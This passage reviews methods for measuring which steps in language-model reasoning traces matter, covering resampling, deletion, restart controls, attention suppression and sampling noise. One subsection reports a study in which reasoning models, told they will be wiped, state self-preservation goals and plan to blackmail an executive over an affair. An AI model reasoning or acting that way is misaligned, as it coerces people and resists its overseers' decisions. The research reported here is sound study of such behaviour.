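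Plans also change what comes later. To measure this, Bogdan and colleagues replaced the final answer with the appearance of a particular later sentence, $S_f$:

$$P(S_f \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(S_f \text{ appears} \mid S_i \text{ replaced by a different meaning})$$

A rollout counts as containing $S_f$ if one of its sentences is similar enough to $S_f$ in meaning. One problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance that the model would later write "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. Adding up the 4s to get 187 lowered the chance of a particular recheck by 22 points. The remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chances of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 points.

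Despite this checking, the trace ended in a wrong answer. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49. A sentence can therefore strongly influence the text that follows but have very little effect on the answer, so the two effects need to be measured separately.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that resampling takes a lot of compute and does not show how one part of a trace depends on another. The formula above does measure this dependence for pairs of sentences, although it measures a total effect. The paper's own method keeps the trace fixed and estimates how each part affected the specific text that followed. This makes it more local than resampling, which replaces the later text.

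The ranking of step types is based on only ten mathematics problems, which the model found neither easy nor impossible. Plans also tend to come earlier than self-checks, when more is still undecided, so the difference in their scores may partly reflect position rather than type. Few replacements for calculations pass the filter, so the scores for calculations are noisy. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten differing replacements. Noise probably doesn't explain why calculations score low, though, because a divergence can't fall below zero and noise tends to raise it.

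### Consequential steps are rare

Du and colleagues resampled far more traces. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics collections and generated ten responses to each problem with each of three small Qwen3 models, for 1,800 responses per model. In most experiments they switched off the models' thinking mode, which produces long traces in which the model often reconsiders. They estimated the self-advantage of every step, which is positive if the step moves the model towards the answer it eventually gave and negative if it moves the model away.

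The smallest model's figure of 1.8 percent is for traces with thinking off. With thinking on, about 0.5 percent of steps were consequential, or about 0.2 percent when measured by the change in the chance of a correct answer.

These numbers partly reflect a cautious method. Du and colleagues counted a step only if they were confident that the change exceeded ten points and came from that step alone, so they left out smaller or more gradual changes. The median change among the steps they counted was about 31 points.

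The types that were most often consequential depended on the thinking mode and on whether the answer was right. The table shows the results for the smallest model on two years of AIME competition problems and GSM8K:

| Responses | Types most often consequential |
|---|---|
| Thinking off, right answer | Doubt and backtracking, self-checks |
| Thinking off, wrong answer | Stating the final answer |
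| Thinking on, right answer | Calculations, doubt and backtracking |
| Thinking on, wrong answer | Stating the final answer |

Stating the final answer ranks first in the wrong responses because the models often seem to make up an answer at the end without having worked towards it. With thinking off, doubts and self-checks were scarce, so their rates are uncertain, but they also ranked first in larger models and across all six collections. With thinking on, doubts ranked first on both sets of AIME problems, and calculations ranked first on the easier GSM8K problems.

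Both groups found that doubt and backtracking matter. They disagree about plans, which do not rank first in any row of the table, and about final answers, which scored lowest in Bogdan and colleagues' data. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Bogdan and colleagues averaged a filtered divergence, while Du and colleagues counted the steps above a threshold. Bogdan and colleagues also excluded text written after the answer had settled and used models several times larger. A step in Du and colleagues' data can be a whole paragraph, so a plan and the calculation that follows it may count as one step.

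Even when few steps are consequential on their own, many small steps can together take a model from near indifference to near certainty. Du and colleagues also sorted the responses by how the probability changed from beginning to end. In wrong responses with thinking on, the probability climbed gradually 59 percent of the time and suddenly 24 percent of the time. In a gradual climb, no single step accounted for even half of the rise. With thinking off, sudden climbs were slightly more common than gradual ones.

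In many other responses, the model was more likely than not to answer correctly at every step. The share of such responses was 24 percent for the smallest model with thinking off and 61 percent with thinking on. Among the models without thinking, it rose from 25 percent for the smallest to 39 percent for the largest. Most of the gain came from problems that the model was already likely to solve at the first step, rather than from recoveries partway through. This fits the finding that consequential steps were common in responses to AIME problems and much less common in responses to GSM8K.

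### Divergence or advantage

Du and colleagues have two objections to measuring importance by divergence. It has no sign, so a step that rescues a solution and a step that ruins one can get the same score. It can also respond to changes that have nothing to do with the answer of interest. Suppose that the correct answer is 19 and that a step has this effect:

| | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Answer 21 |
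|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After the step | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The divergence is about 0.90, a large value, but the chance of a correct answer has not changed.

Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which steps helped the model solve the problem should ignore the switch from 20 to 21. Someone who wants to know which steps changed the model's conclusion should not. The advantage would also pick up the switch if the reward were for answering 21, as it would be if the trace ended in that answer. But a researcher has to choose one target answer in advance, while a divergence covers them all. (A divergence has a technical drawback of its own. It is infinite if an answer appears after some replacement but never when the step stays in place, so a program has to adjust the counts.)

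The same rollouts also give success rates, so the sign of a step's effect is easy to recover. Bogdan and colleagues plot accuracy along the trace for this reason and call it more intuitive, but they rank sentences by divergence.

The meaning filter can be used with either measure. With the filter, the advantage compares a step only with alternatives that differ in meaning. Du and colleagues did not measure this version because they saw no simple way to decide whether two differently worded steps differ in meaning. In the example of a step that the model writes 90 percent of the time, the advantage is 6 points without the filter and 60 with it, so dropping the filter would give a steadier estimate, but of the smaller number.

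### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

A jump in the success rate is often taken to mark the point where the reasoning made a solution possible. Yigit Bulut tested this in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* by comparing each prefix with a fresh attempt at the problem.

The comparison matters because researchers usually limit how long a continuation can be, and the limit can create a jump by itself. Imagine a problem that a model always solves if it can write 3,000 tokens:

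| Length of prefix | Tokens still needed | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1,900 | 1,100 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

With the lower limit, the success rate jumps from 0 to 100 percent between tokens 1,900 and 2,000 because the remaining work has just become short enough to fit within the limit. The jump makes whatever the model wrote there look like the key insight. Bulut found real cases of this in early tests. Some problems with an apparent breakthrough halfway through could be solved from a prefix of only 16 tokens once continuations could run to 4,096 tokens.

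The control gives a fresh attempt as many tokens as the prefix and its continuation have together. If $t$ is the length of the prefix and $B$ is the limit on the continuation, the value of the prefix is

$$\mathrm{adv}(t) = \hat p(t; B) - \hat R(t + B)$$

Here $\hat p(t;B)$ is the success rate when the model continues from the prefix, and $\hat R(t+B)$ is the success rate when it starts again with $t+B$ tokens. In the example, continuing from a 2,000-token prefix and restarting with 3,024 tokens both succeed every time, so the prefix gives no advantage over restarting.

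Bulut ran two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems, which gave 178 cases. For each case, Bulut cut one original trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and generated four continuations of up to 1,024 reasoning tokens from each cut. A prefix counted as solving the problem if at least three of the four continuations succeeded and the success rate stayed that high at the next cut. It counted as valuable in itself if its success rate also exceeded the restart's by at least 50 percentage points.

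| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| No cut reached a stable success rate of 75 percent | 84 |
| The model succeeded from the first 16 tokens or fewer | 43 |
| A restart of 4,096 tokens succeeded at least 75 percent of the time | 37 |
| The model succeeded only from the last cut | 8 |
| The prefix did not beat the restart by enough | 5 |
| The prefix had value that a restart could not match | 1 |

Only 51 of the 178 cases could have shown a breakthrough partway through, because the model never succeeded in 84 and succeeded almost from the start in 43. Eight of the 51 succeeded only from the last cut and could not qualify, because no later cut existed to confirm them. One breakthrough in the remaining 43 cases is still rare. The count also depends somewhat on the margin. Three cases cleared it, but Bulut classed two of them under restarts because a 4,096-token attempt also solved them. Lowering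 the margin to 25 points would have added four more.

Long prefixes still had some value. Bulut examined 13 Ministral traces in which success first appeared at the last cut. Nine allowed an exact comparison at equal token budgets, and continuing from the prefix beat restarting in all nine, by a median of 31 points. But with 8,192 tokens, restarts reached the 75 percent threshold in 11 of the 13 traces. The model's earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and only occasionally, if ever, led to a solution that a longer fresh attempt would have missed.

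Restarts also showed why the models failed. Among the newer problems that Ministral did not solve almost immediately, the share it solved from scratch rose from 0 to 79 percent as the token budget increased from 1,024 to 8,192. For Gemma, the share stayed between 10 and 12 percent. Ministral mostly needed more tokens, but Gemma could not solve most of the problems at any budget tested.

This doesn't contradict the large step effects that Bogdan and colleagues found, because the restart control measures the value of a whole prefix. If neither the continuation nor the restart had a token limit, $\mathrm{adv}(t)$ would be the sum of the advantages of all steps up to $t$. For example, a model's chance of success could start at 70 percent, fall to 20 percent after a mistake, and return to 70 percent when the model corrects it. The correction would have an advantage of 50 percentage points, although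 the prefix would have no advantage over a fresh start.

Similarly, in the trace about binary digits, the success rate fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as the model pursued the wrong answer of 20, and then sentence 13 raised it sharply. Sentence 13 helped partly by undoing damage from the sentences before it. A fresh attempt might have avoided that damage, but sentence 13 was still just as important to this trace.

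Bulut's count also rests on limited data. With four attempts, a prefix whose true success rate is 50 percent has a 31 percent chance of at least three successes. Bulut therefore ran four more attempts in 148 ambiguous cases, and 55 of them still had between three and five successes out of eight. Both models were small and ran at reduced numerical precision, and each case had only one original trace. Budgets were equal in tokens but not necessarily in computation. Discussion of "aha moments" began with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model trained by reinforcement learning, and Bulut suggests testing a model of that kind next.

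## Interference between steps

When a sentence is removed from a reasoning trace, the model can write it again a few lines later or reach the same conclusion through different steps. A step's measured effect therefore depends on the other steps in the trace, including some that the model writes only because the step was removed.

Statisticians call dependence of this kind interference or carryover. Interference means that one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, as when one child's vaccination protects a classmate. Carryover means that an earlier treatment affects later results in the same unit. It is a common problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes one drug and then switches to another. If the first drug is still in the blood, it distorts the results for the second, so many trials leave a gap between the two, called a washout period.

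In a resampling experiment, the units are rollouts, which don't interfere with each other because the program samples each one separately. Within a trace, the steps show carryover with no washout period, since every sentence stays in the prefix for all later sentences. As a result, one step's effect depends on which others occur, and "interference between steps" is a loose but convenient name for this dependence.

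### Why single-step effects do not add up

In the invented plan-and-check example, a model that writes both a plan and a check succeeds 90 percent of the time. Suppose a researcher starts with both steps and deletes one or both, without letting the model replace them:

| Deleted | Success rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 80% | 10 points |
| Check | 70% | 20 points |
| Plan and check | 20% | 70 points |

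The two single deletions cost 30 points in total, less than half of what the joint deletion costs. The plan and the check are partial substitutes, so each makes up for most of the loss of the other. The usual measure of this is the interaction,

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = 0.9 - 0.7 - 0.8 + 0.2 = -0.4$$

where the subscripts show whether the plan and the check are present. Effects add up only if $I$ is zero. When two steps need each other, $I$ is positive and the single effects add up to too much. If the model succeeded 90 percent of the time with both steps and 10 percent otherwise, deleting either step would cost 80 points, and so would deleting both.

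One way to make the steps' credits sum to their combined effect is to credit each step with how much it changes the expected outcome given the text before it, as the advantage does. The credit then depends on the order of the steps. The plan adds 50 points if it comes before the check, but only 10 if it comes after.

Testing every combination is impossible for a real trace. One with 144 sentences has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

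An essential step can look unimportant when later steps make up for its change or removal. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) points out that if the model regenerates the continuation, it may correct the changed step or reason another way. If the researcher keeps the original continuation, the later steps may still contain information that the deleted step supplied.

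### Removing many steps at once

Deleting steps together shows how large this redundancy is. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested four reasoning models on 210 mathematics problems, with three traces per problem, and analysed the 1,880 traces that ended in a right answer. When they deleted one step at a time, the answer stayed the same in more than 90 percent of cases. They also cut each trace after each successive step and forced an answer at each cut, to find the earliest cut that gave the right answer. On average, between 61 and 93 percent of the steps came after that point, depending on the model and the problem set.

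The second figure is more useful because it describes a joint removal. A finished trace usually states its answer, so the model can often copy the answer no matter which other step is missing. Zhai and colleagues treat the results of single deletions as an upper bound on the share of indispensable steps. This bound holds for steps that no other step can replace, but it does not limit how many steps the model needs, because a trace with two separate routes to the answer still works if either route is removed, but not if both are.

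Even the joint figure requires careful interpretation. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the model needed only the first step in at least half of the traces. The test never tried zero steps, so the model may have been able to answer many of these problems without writing anything. An outside reader, GPT-4o-mini, needed more of the text. On MATH problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking could do without 91 percent of the steps in its own traces, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only 31 percent.

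Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* to avoid these problems. They used only problems that the model got wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning. They deleted any step that stated the answer or was enough by itself to produce it, then cut the trace at the earliest point from which the model could reliably answer. They then tried removing the remaining steps one after another, and kept a removal only if at least four of five sampled answers were still right. The shortened text also had to stay reasonably probable under the model, to avoid text that the model would never write.

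Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, about 18 to 31 percent of the steps survived on average. After the easy problems, stated answers and later rechecks were excluded, the models could still do without more than two thirds of the remaining steps at the same time.

Deleting steps in a different order can leave a different surviving core, though. Suppose a calculation and a check of it are each enough to support the answer. If the procedure tries to delete the calculation first, it removes it and then has to keep the check, whereas if it starts with the check, it keeps the calculation. Whether a step counts as important therefore depends on the order of deletion as much as on the step itself.

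Nikankin and colleagues tried three orders. Ranking steps by their influence inside the network gave the smallest cores in nine of ten comparisons with a random order. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out and rank the important steps gave larger cores than the random order in all ten. (The random version had an advantage in that it tried to remove every step, which took much longer.)

They then trained a small classifier to tell core steps from removable ones, using only the model's activations from before it wrote anything after the step. The classifier was right at least 80 percent of the time. This is some evidence that a step's importance depends mostly on what came before it, rather than on whether a backup appears later. But the task was easier than it sounds, because they left out the steps that survived the first round of removals but not the second, which are probably the ones with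 substitutes.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, which scores steps by how often corrupting them makes the answer wrong, gives a weaker hint of interference. It reports that after pruning, the average score of the retained steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88 and the lowest from 0.21 to 0.67. Pruning may have made these steps more necessary by removing others that could substitute for them. But dropping low-scoring steps would raise both numbers even if no step's score had changed.

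### Resampling until an idea stays away

Deletion can show that a model doesn't need a sentence, but it leaves in place later text that the model might never have written without it. Resampling avoids that and lets the idea come back. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling repeatedly. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and sample a new continuation.
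2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the target, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. If the similarity is above a cutoff, keep the new text up to that sentence, cut there, add one to the count and sample again.
4. Stop when no sentence in the newest continuation passes the cutoff, or when the count reaches a preset limit.

A sentence's resilience is the number of times its idea returns as the procedure repeatedly cuts it and resamples. Suppose the target is sentence 10. The first continuation repeats the idea at sentence 25, so the procedure keeps new sentences 10 to 24 and resamples from 25. The idea returns at sentence 31, but not after the procedure cuts it again, so the resilience is 2.

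If an idea had the same chance $r$ of returning in every round, its average resilience would be $r/(1-r)$. An average of 1 would correspond to a 50 percent chance and an average of 4 to an 80 percent chance, so even a low score means the idea returns fairly often. The score is also biased upward for early sentences because more text follows them, and a longer continuation has more sentences that might exceed the cutoff, the median similarity, by chance.

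Macar and colleagues applied the method to their blackmail scenario, using 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampling 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge model placed each response in one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Another model labelled the sentences by their role in the reasoning, such as planning, identifying leverage over the executive, or stating a wish to survive.

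Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about 1 to 4 rounds.

To find out whether the idea affected the decision, they defined a second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

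The symbols are those of ordinary counterfactual importance, but the condition now covers every new sentence $T_j$ instead of only the first.

Self-preservation statements scored about 0.001 to 0.003 on this measure. For a model that blackmails half the time, a divergence this small means its blackmail rate changes by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 rollouts. Planning sentences scored higher. One example is a plan to email Kyle, the executive, and make it clear "that his affair will be exposed". Macar and colleagues also report higher resilience and importance for sentences that identify leverage. The single-step measure had shown little difference between the categories.

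### Filtering an idea out or forbidding it

A researcher can get rollouts in which an idea never appears either by sampling ordinary rollouts and discarding those in which the idea returns, or by stopping the model from writing it and letting everything else proceed. The two methods can give quite different results, because discarding rollouts selects on text that the model wrote after the intervention.

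Suppose that, once the target sentence is gone, the next stretch of reasoning is equally likely to be good or bad. Good reasoning usually leads the model back to the missing idea:

| Next stretch of text | Share of rollouts | Idea returns | Success without the idea | Share of rollouts left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Bad | 50% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Filtering discards most of the good rollouts and keeps most of the bad ones, so the success rate is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. Forbidding the idea leaves the mixture of good and bad text unchanged and gives $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50$. If the model also succeeded half the time with the original sentence in place, the idea would have no effect, but filtering would still show a loss of 18 points. This loss corresponds to a divergence of about 0.07, more than twenty times the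 highest value for self-preservation.

The general relationship is simple. Let $c$ be a continuation that never contains the idea, $P(c)$ its ordinary probability, and $r_j$ the chance, given the text so far, that the idea appears at sentence $j$. Then

$$P_{\text{filter}}(c) \propto P(c) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{forbid}}(c) = \frac{P(c)}{\prod_j (1-r_j)}$$

Filtering under-represents continuations that were likely to bring the idea back but happened not to. A researcher who could estimate each $r_j$ could correct for this by weighting each surviving rollout by $1/\prod_j(1-r_j)$. In the example, the good survivors would get a weight of 5 and the bad ones 1.25, which restores the 0.50. Marginal structural models, the method behind the revised zidovudine estimate, use the same kind of weights to adjust for doctors' prescribing habits.

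The resilience procedure comes close to forbidding an idea. When the idea returns, the procedure keeps the text before it and resamples from that point, so that much of the earlier reasoning stays in the sample.

It is not an exact match, for two reasons. Limiting the number of rounds reintroduces some selection. If every run in the example got at most ten continuations, about 11 percent of the good runs would still contain the idea at the end, and discarding them would lower the success rate to 0.48. The procedure also cuts the text at the closest match to the idea rather than the first, so a weaker statement of the idea can remain before the cut.

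The published description of Macar and colleagues' measure fits either filtering or forbidding. Their formula is a conditional probability, which for ordinary rollouts means filtering. They also describe using the resilience analysis "to identify rollouts" in which the content is gone, which sounds like a filter too. But they say the measure derives from the repeated resampling, and their conference abstract describes resampling repeatedly so that similar content does not reappear. If the rollouts are the final products of that loop, the measure is close to forbidding. The pseudocode doesn't resolve this, because it returns only the count of rounds and never records an outcome.

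The self-preservation result is fairly safe under both. To hide a real effect, selection would have to cancel it almost exactly in four different models. Macar and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on the measure. When they inserted self-preservation statements into traces, the rate of blackmail barely changed, whether the sentences were handwritten or resampled. Their labelling rules also counted plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation, so the category included some sentences that might have been expected to matter.

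The high score for planning is harder to interpret. When an idea keeps returning, few rollouts lack it, and those few are likely to be unusual, so any selection effect would be strongest here. Planning is also very close to the outcome. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without planning to at some point, so rollouts that never include such a plan will contain little blackmail almost by definition. Forbidding the plan has the same problem, because a model that is not allowed to plan blackmail will mostly do something else.

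Even complete removal affects only the text the model writes. The emails in the prompt, which announce that the company will wipe the assistant at 5 p.m., stay in place throughout. A model could respond to that threat without stating that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation influences the model's behavior.

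### Direct links between sentences

Researchers can also study how steps depend on each other by mapping which earlier sentences affect which later ones. Bogdan and colleagues' sentence-to-sentence importance does this, but it measures total effects, including those that pass through intermediate sentences. A plan can score highly for its effect on a conclusion even if the conclusion depends directly only on the calculation in between.

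To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues used attention suppression. Attention is how a language model takes information from earlier tokens when it processes a new one. They kept the text of the trace fixed and, in every layer, blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence. They then measured how much the model's predictions for each later token changed. The effect on a later sentence is the log of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the block, averaged over the sentence's tokens.

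In statistical terms, this is a controlled direct effect, with the words in between held fixed as the model wrote them. The internal states at those words can still change, because they also lose access to the blocked sentence. Some of the measured effect may therefore pass through the sentences in between, even though their text stays the same.

As Bogdan and colleagues note, the method assumes that token predictions capture what a sentence means and that blocking attention doesn't put the model into a state so unnatural that its predictions stop being informative. They checked the results against resampling, which needs neither assumption. The maps from the two methods were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

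They consider these correlations substantial, since resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. The higher correlation for nearby sentences is consistent with this explanation, because nearby sentences have fewer indirect routes between them. A correlation of 0.20 still leaves most of the variation in either map unexplained. It supports the claim that both methods detect some real dependence, but it is too weak to justify substituting one method for the other on a particular pair of sentences.

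When no attention is blocked, some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrate on a handful of earlier sentences, most often plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks. Sentences that received more of this attention also tended to have larger effects on later sentences when resampled, with a correlation of 0.22. Self-checks had scored low for their effect on the final answer, so a sentence can apparently receive a lot of attention from later text without changing that answer.

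Models that reason in hidden vectors have long-range links too: *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* found that information can jump across their steps.

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deletes text instead of blocking attention. It removes one sentence of the question or trace at a time, feeds the rest back to the model, and records how probable each later sentence is. It then fits a linear equation for each later sentence $t$:

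$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t \mid \text{earlier text}) = \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I_\tau + u_t$$

The left side is the average log probability of the tokens in sentence $t$. $I_\tau$ is 1 if the earlier sentence $\tau$ is present and 0 otherwise, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ is an error term. The coefficient $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of sentence $\tau$ on sentence $t$. If the average log probability falls from −0.2 to −0.9 when $\tau$ is missing, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is 0.7, and the tokens in sentence $t$ are about half as probable on average.

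| Method | What the researcher changes | Text after the change | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-to-sentence importance | Replaces a sentence by resampling | The model rewrites it | Embeddings can tell whether two sentences share a meaning |
| Attention suppression | Blocks attention to a sentence | Stays fixed | The blocked model still behaves normally |
| AttriCoT | Deletes a sentence | Stays fixed | The effects of different sentences add up |

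The last two methods take much less compute than resampling because the model only processes the trace about once per sentence and generates no new text. But they can measure effects only on sentences that are already in the trace. They are also sensitive to wording. If a trace contains "let w be the width" and later "w = 5", deleting the first sentence makes the second improbable, although without the definition the model might have written "the width is 5".

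*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares the methods by deleting each method's top-ranked sentences together, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and adding up how much the probability of the later sentence falls. On school-level word problems, AttriCoT's total was 3 to 19 percent higher than that of the better version of attention suppression, depending on the model. On logic puzzles the two were nearly level, with attention suppression slightly ahead for one model. Rankings by language models that only read the trace did much worse. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it scores methods by how deleting text affects log probability, which is what AttriCoT measures.

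The linear equation makes the doubtful assumption that the effects of deleting different sentences add up. Suppose two sentences both state that a total is 187, and deleting either one lowers the average log probability of the next sentence by 0.05. The equation then predicts a drop of 0.10 if both are deleted, but the real drop could be 2 or more, because the model no longer has the number. If the equation is fitted only to single deletions, with no penalty on the coefficients, each $\beta$ is just the drop from one deletion, and the data don't show the effect of deleting both sentences together.

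A second version of AttriCoT also deletes random pairs of sentences, using as many pairs as there are single deletions. It improved the scores on the word problems by less than 1 percent. This might mean that interactions are rare, but the test could easily have missed them. If a trace and question together have 100 sentences, they contain 4,950 pairs. This version samples about 2 percent of those, and the sentences in most random pairs have little to do with each other. The equation also has no interaction term. When two sentences in a sampled pair state the same fact, the fit can only divide the loss from deleting both between them, although neither sentence matters much while the other is present.

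## Sampling noise and the number of rollouts needed

Measuring the same step twice rarely gives the same estimate. Suppose a model succeeds half the time from some prefix, and a researcher samples two batches of 50 rollouts from it. More than a third of the time, the two success rates will differ by ten percentage points or more by chance. Du and colleagues use ten points as their threshold for a consequential step.

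### The error in a difference between success rates

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the score of a single rollout has a variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate. This is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. Averaging $n$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $n$. The variances of two separate batches add up when we subtract one success rate from the other, so the standard error of the difference is

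$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With 50 rollouts in each batch and success rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 10 percentage points. Most steps have a much smaller effect than the self-check, which raised the success rate from 52 to 94 percent. The standard error of that estimate was about 8 points, so the effect was more than five standard errors from zero.

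Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. A difference usually counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of estimates to clear that bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest change that a test detects with 80 percent power is therefore

$$\delta_{\min} \approx (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

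For 50 rollouts per prefix, Du and colleagues calculate a worst case of about 0.28. When the success rate is near 10 percent, the figure is about 0.17. Solving the formula for $n$ shows that a change of 0.10 can require 392 rollouts per prefix. Halving the change quadruples the number of rollouts:

| True change | Rollouts per prefix, worst case | Tokens for a trace of 144 sentences |
|---|---|---|
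| 0.28 | 50 | 15 million |
| 0.20 | 98 | 30 million |
| 0.10 | 392 | 119 million |
| 0.05 | 1,568 | 475 million |

(The last column assumes a trace of 4,208 tokens and rollouts half as long on average.)

The last row is realistic. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution in which the model's chance of success fell from 89 to 19 percent. The total fall of 70 points was statistically clear, but the average change from one paragraph to the next was about five points, and no single change was clear. Across three reasoning models and five sets of competition problems, 16 rollouts per prefix were enough to resolve only 2.3 to 24.0 percent of the changes between neighbouring prefixes.

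### What the meaning filter costs

Bogdan and colleagues keep only the replacements that differ in meaning, which shrinks the sample. If 5 percent of 100 replacements differ, five rollouts remain, and their success rate can have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/5}$, or about 0.22. A 95 percent interval would cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The number remaining is also random, and about one time in eight it would be two or fewer. Collecting 392 differing replacements would take about 7,840 rollouts from this prefix.

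Du and colleagues object to the filter for this reason. But a noisy estimate of a large effect can be more informative than a steady estimate of a tiny one. Suppose the model succeeds 80 percent of the time after its usual step and 20 percent of the time after a step with a different meaning, which it writes 5 percent of the time. With 100 rollouts on each side, the two measures look like this:

| Measure | True value | Standard error |
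|---|---|---|
| Contrast, with the filter | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Advantage, without the filter | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The filtered estimate is typically more than three standard errors from zero, while the unfiltered estimate is only half a standard error away. Five rollouts are too few for the standard error to be reliable, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion. If the different steps succeeded as often as the usual one, four or more failures in five rollouts would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The objection about variance is correct, but dropping the filter would not make this step easier to find.

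### Why estimated divergences run high

A difference between two success rates can come out too high or too low, and these errors cancel when a researcher averages over many steps. Errors in a Kullback–Leibler divergence do not cancel in this way. A divergence can't be negative, so if a step has no effect, any accidental difference between the two batches pushes the estimate above zero. With $K$ reasonably common answers and batches of $n_1$ and $n_2$ rollouts, the average estimate for a step with no effect is roughly

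$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

With five possible answers and two batches of 100 rollouts, the expected divergence from sampling noise alone is 0.04. If the meaning filter leaves only five rollouts in one batch, it rises to about 0.42. A real change from an even split between two answers to a 90 to 10 split has a divergence of only 0.51, so a ranking by divergence can easily put a step with few remaining rollouts above one that matters.

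*Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that the direct estimate, which inserts the observed frequencies into the formula, has, strictly speaking, infinite bias, because an answer from the first batch may be missing from the second. Programs therefore adjust the frequencies in the second batch so that none is zero.

With small batches, the size of the adjustment can greatly change the divergence. Suppose one of five filtered rollouts ends in the answer 21, and none of the 100 rollouts that keep the original step does. That answer alone adds 0.74 to the divergence if the program gives the missing answer a probability of 0.005, and 1.98 if it uses 0.00001. Studies that report divergences therefore need to state the adjustment along with the number of rollouts.

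*Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) describes a better estimator, which does about as well with $n$ samples as the adjusted estimate does with $n \ln n$. That result concerns worst-case error when there are very many possible answers, so on a mathematics problem with four or five common answers, 100 rollouts with this estimator won't necessarily be as accurate as 460 with the adjusted estimate. A simpler safeguard is to repeatedly shuffle the rollouts between the two batches at random and recalculate the divergence, to see how large it gets by chance.

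### Testing hundreds of steps

If none of the 300 steps in a trace has any effect, testing each at the 5 percent level will still produce 15 significant results on average. Because neighbouring tests share a batch of rollouts, false positives can also occur in adjacent pairs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, limits the expected share of false findings among the steps that a researcher selects. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and selects the first $k$ steps, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false findings, often 0.05. If only one of the 300 steps matters, its p-value generally has to be below 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. With 50 rollouts per prefix, the step's effect would have to be about 0.45 for an 80 percent chance of falling below that threshold, compared with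 0.28 for a single test.

Du and colleagues avoid much of this cost by pooling neighbouring prefixes. If 25 steps in a row leave the success rate unchanged, the rollouts from all of their prefixes estimate the same number and together form a batch of 1,250. The difference between two batches of that size has a standard error of at most 0.02, so a change of 0.10 stands out clearly. The difficulty is finding out which steps leave the success rate unchanged. Their method has four stages:

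1. Count how many of the 50 rollouts from each prefix reach the target answer.
2. Divide the trace into segments with a constant success rate. The boundaries between segments are called changepoints.
3. Keep a boundary only if the probability that the change exceeds ten points is at least 95 percent.
4. Discard the boundary if the data cannot place it at a single step.

The second stage uses an algorithm called PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time. For a segment with $K$ successes in $N$ rollouts and a success rate of $\hat p = K/N$, the cost is

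$$C = -\big[K \log \hat p + (N-K)\log(1-\hat p)\big]$$

A segment's cost is low when a single success rate fits it well. PELT finds the division of the trace with the lowest total cost, including a fixed penalty for each boundary. Without the penalty, it would divide the trace at nearly every random fluctuation.

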